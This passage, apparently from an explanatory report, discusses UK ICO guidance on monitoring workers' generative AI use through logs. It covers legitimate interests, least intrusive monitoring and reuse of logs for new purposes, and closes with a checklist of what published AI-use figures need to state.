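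An employer may instead be able to rely on its legitimate interests. It would need to show that the study has a proper purpose, that the monitoring is necessary for that purpose, and that workers' rights do not outweigh it. Workers can object to monitoring justified in this way, although their right to object is not absolute. Researchers can still make participation voluntary, as research ethics normally requires, even if consent is not the legal basis for processing the data.

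The ICO also tells employers to use the least intrusive method of monitoring and to inform workers about it, unless the case is one of the rare ones that justify secrecy. Employers must assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers, for example because it could affect their pay. For the invented company, the least intrusive method would probably be a list of active days without message text.

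Employers need to take particular care when they reuse a log for a new purpose. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer collects data on office network connections to plan desk space. Before using the data to manage performance, it should find a new lawful basis and show that the new use is necessary and proportionate. A company that keeps AI logs to manage licences would face the same issue if it wanted to rank staff by their use of AI.

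Another example is software that times how long people spend in a case management system. Some workers have adjustments that let them do certain tasks outside the system, so it is unfair to judge their performance on those times alone. An AI log could mislead a manager in the same way if it misses approved tools outside the employer's account. The safest arrangement is for outside researchers to hold the file linking survey answers to logs and give the employer only totals, with no figures for teams so small that someone could be identified.

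### What a published figure should state

*TED-On* (2019) adapts a framework that survey researchers use to document errors so that it also covers records from online platforms. For figures on generative AI use at work, readers need at least the following:

- the group in the denominator, such as all employees or licence holders
- the tools and accounts covered, and whether automatic features and private use count
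- the dates, the reference period and the least amount of use that makes someone a user
- the unit, such as people, days, hours, messages or tokens
- the exact survey question, or the rule that turns log entries into users
- how many people the researchers invited, how many answered and how many agreed to share logs
- whether workers knew that their employer could see their use, and whether they had a target or a cap
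- any weighting or correction, with the assumed error rates and the range of results they give
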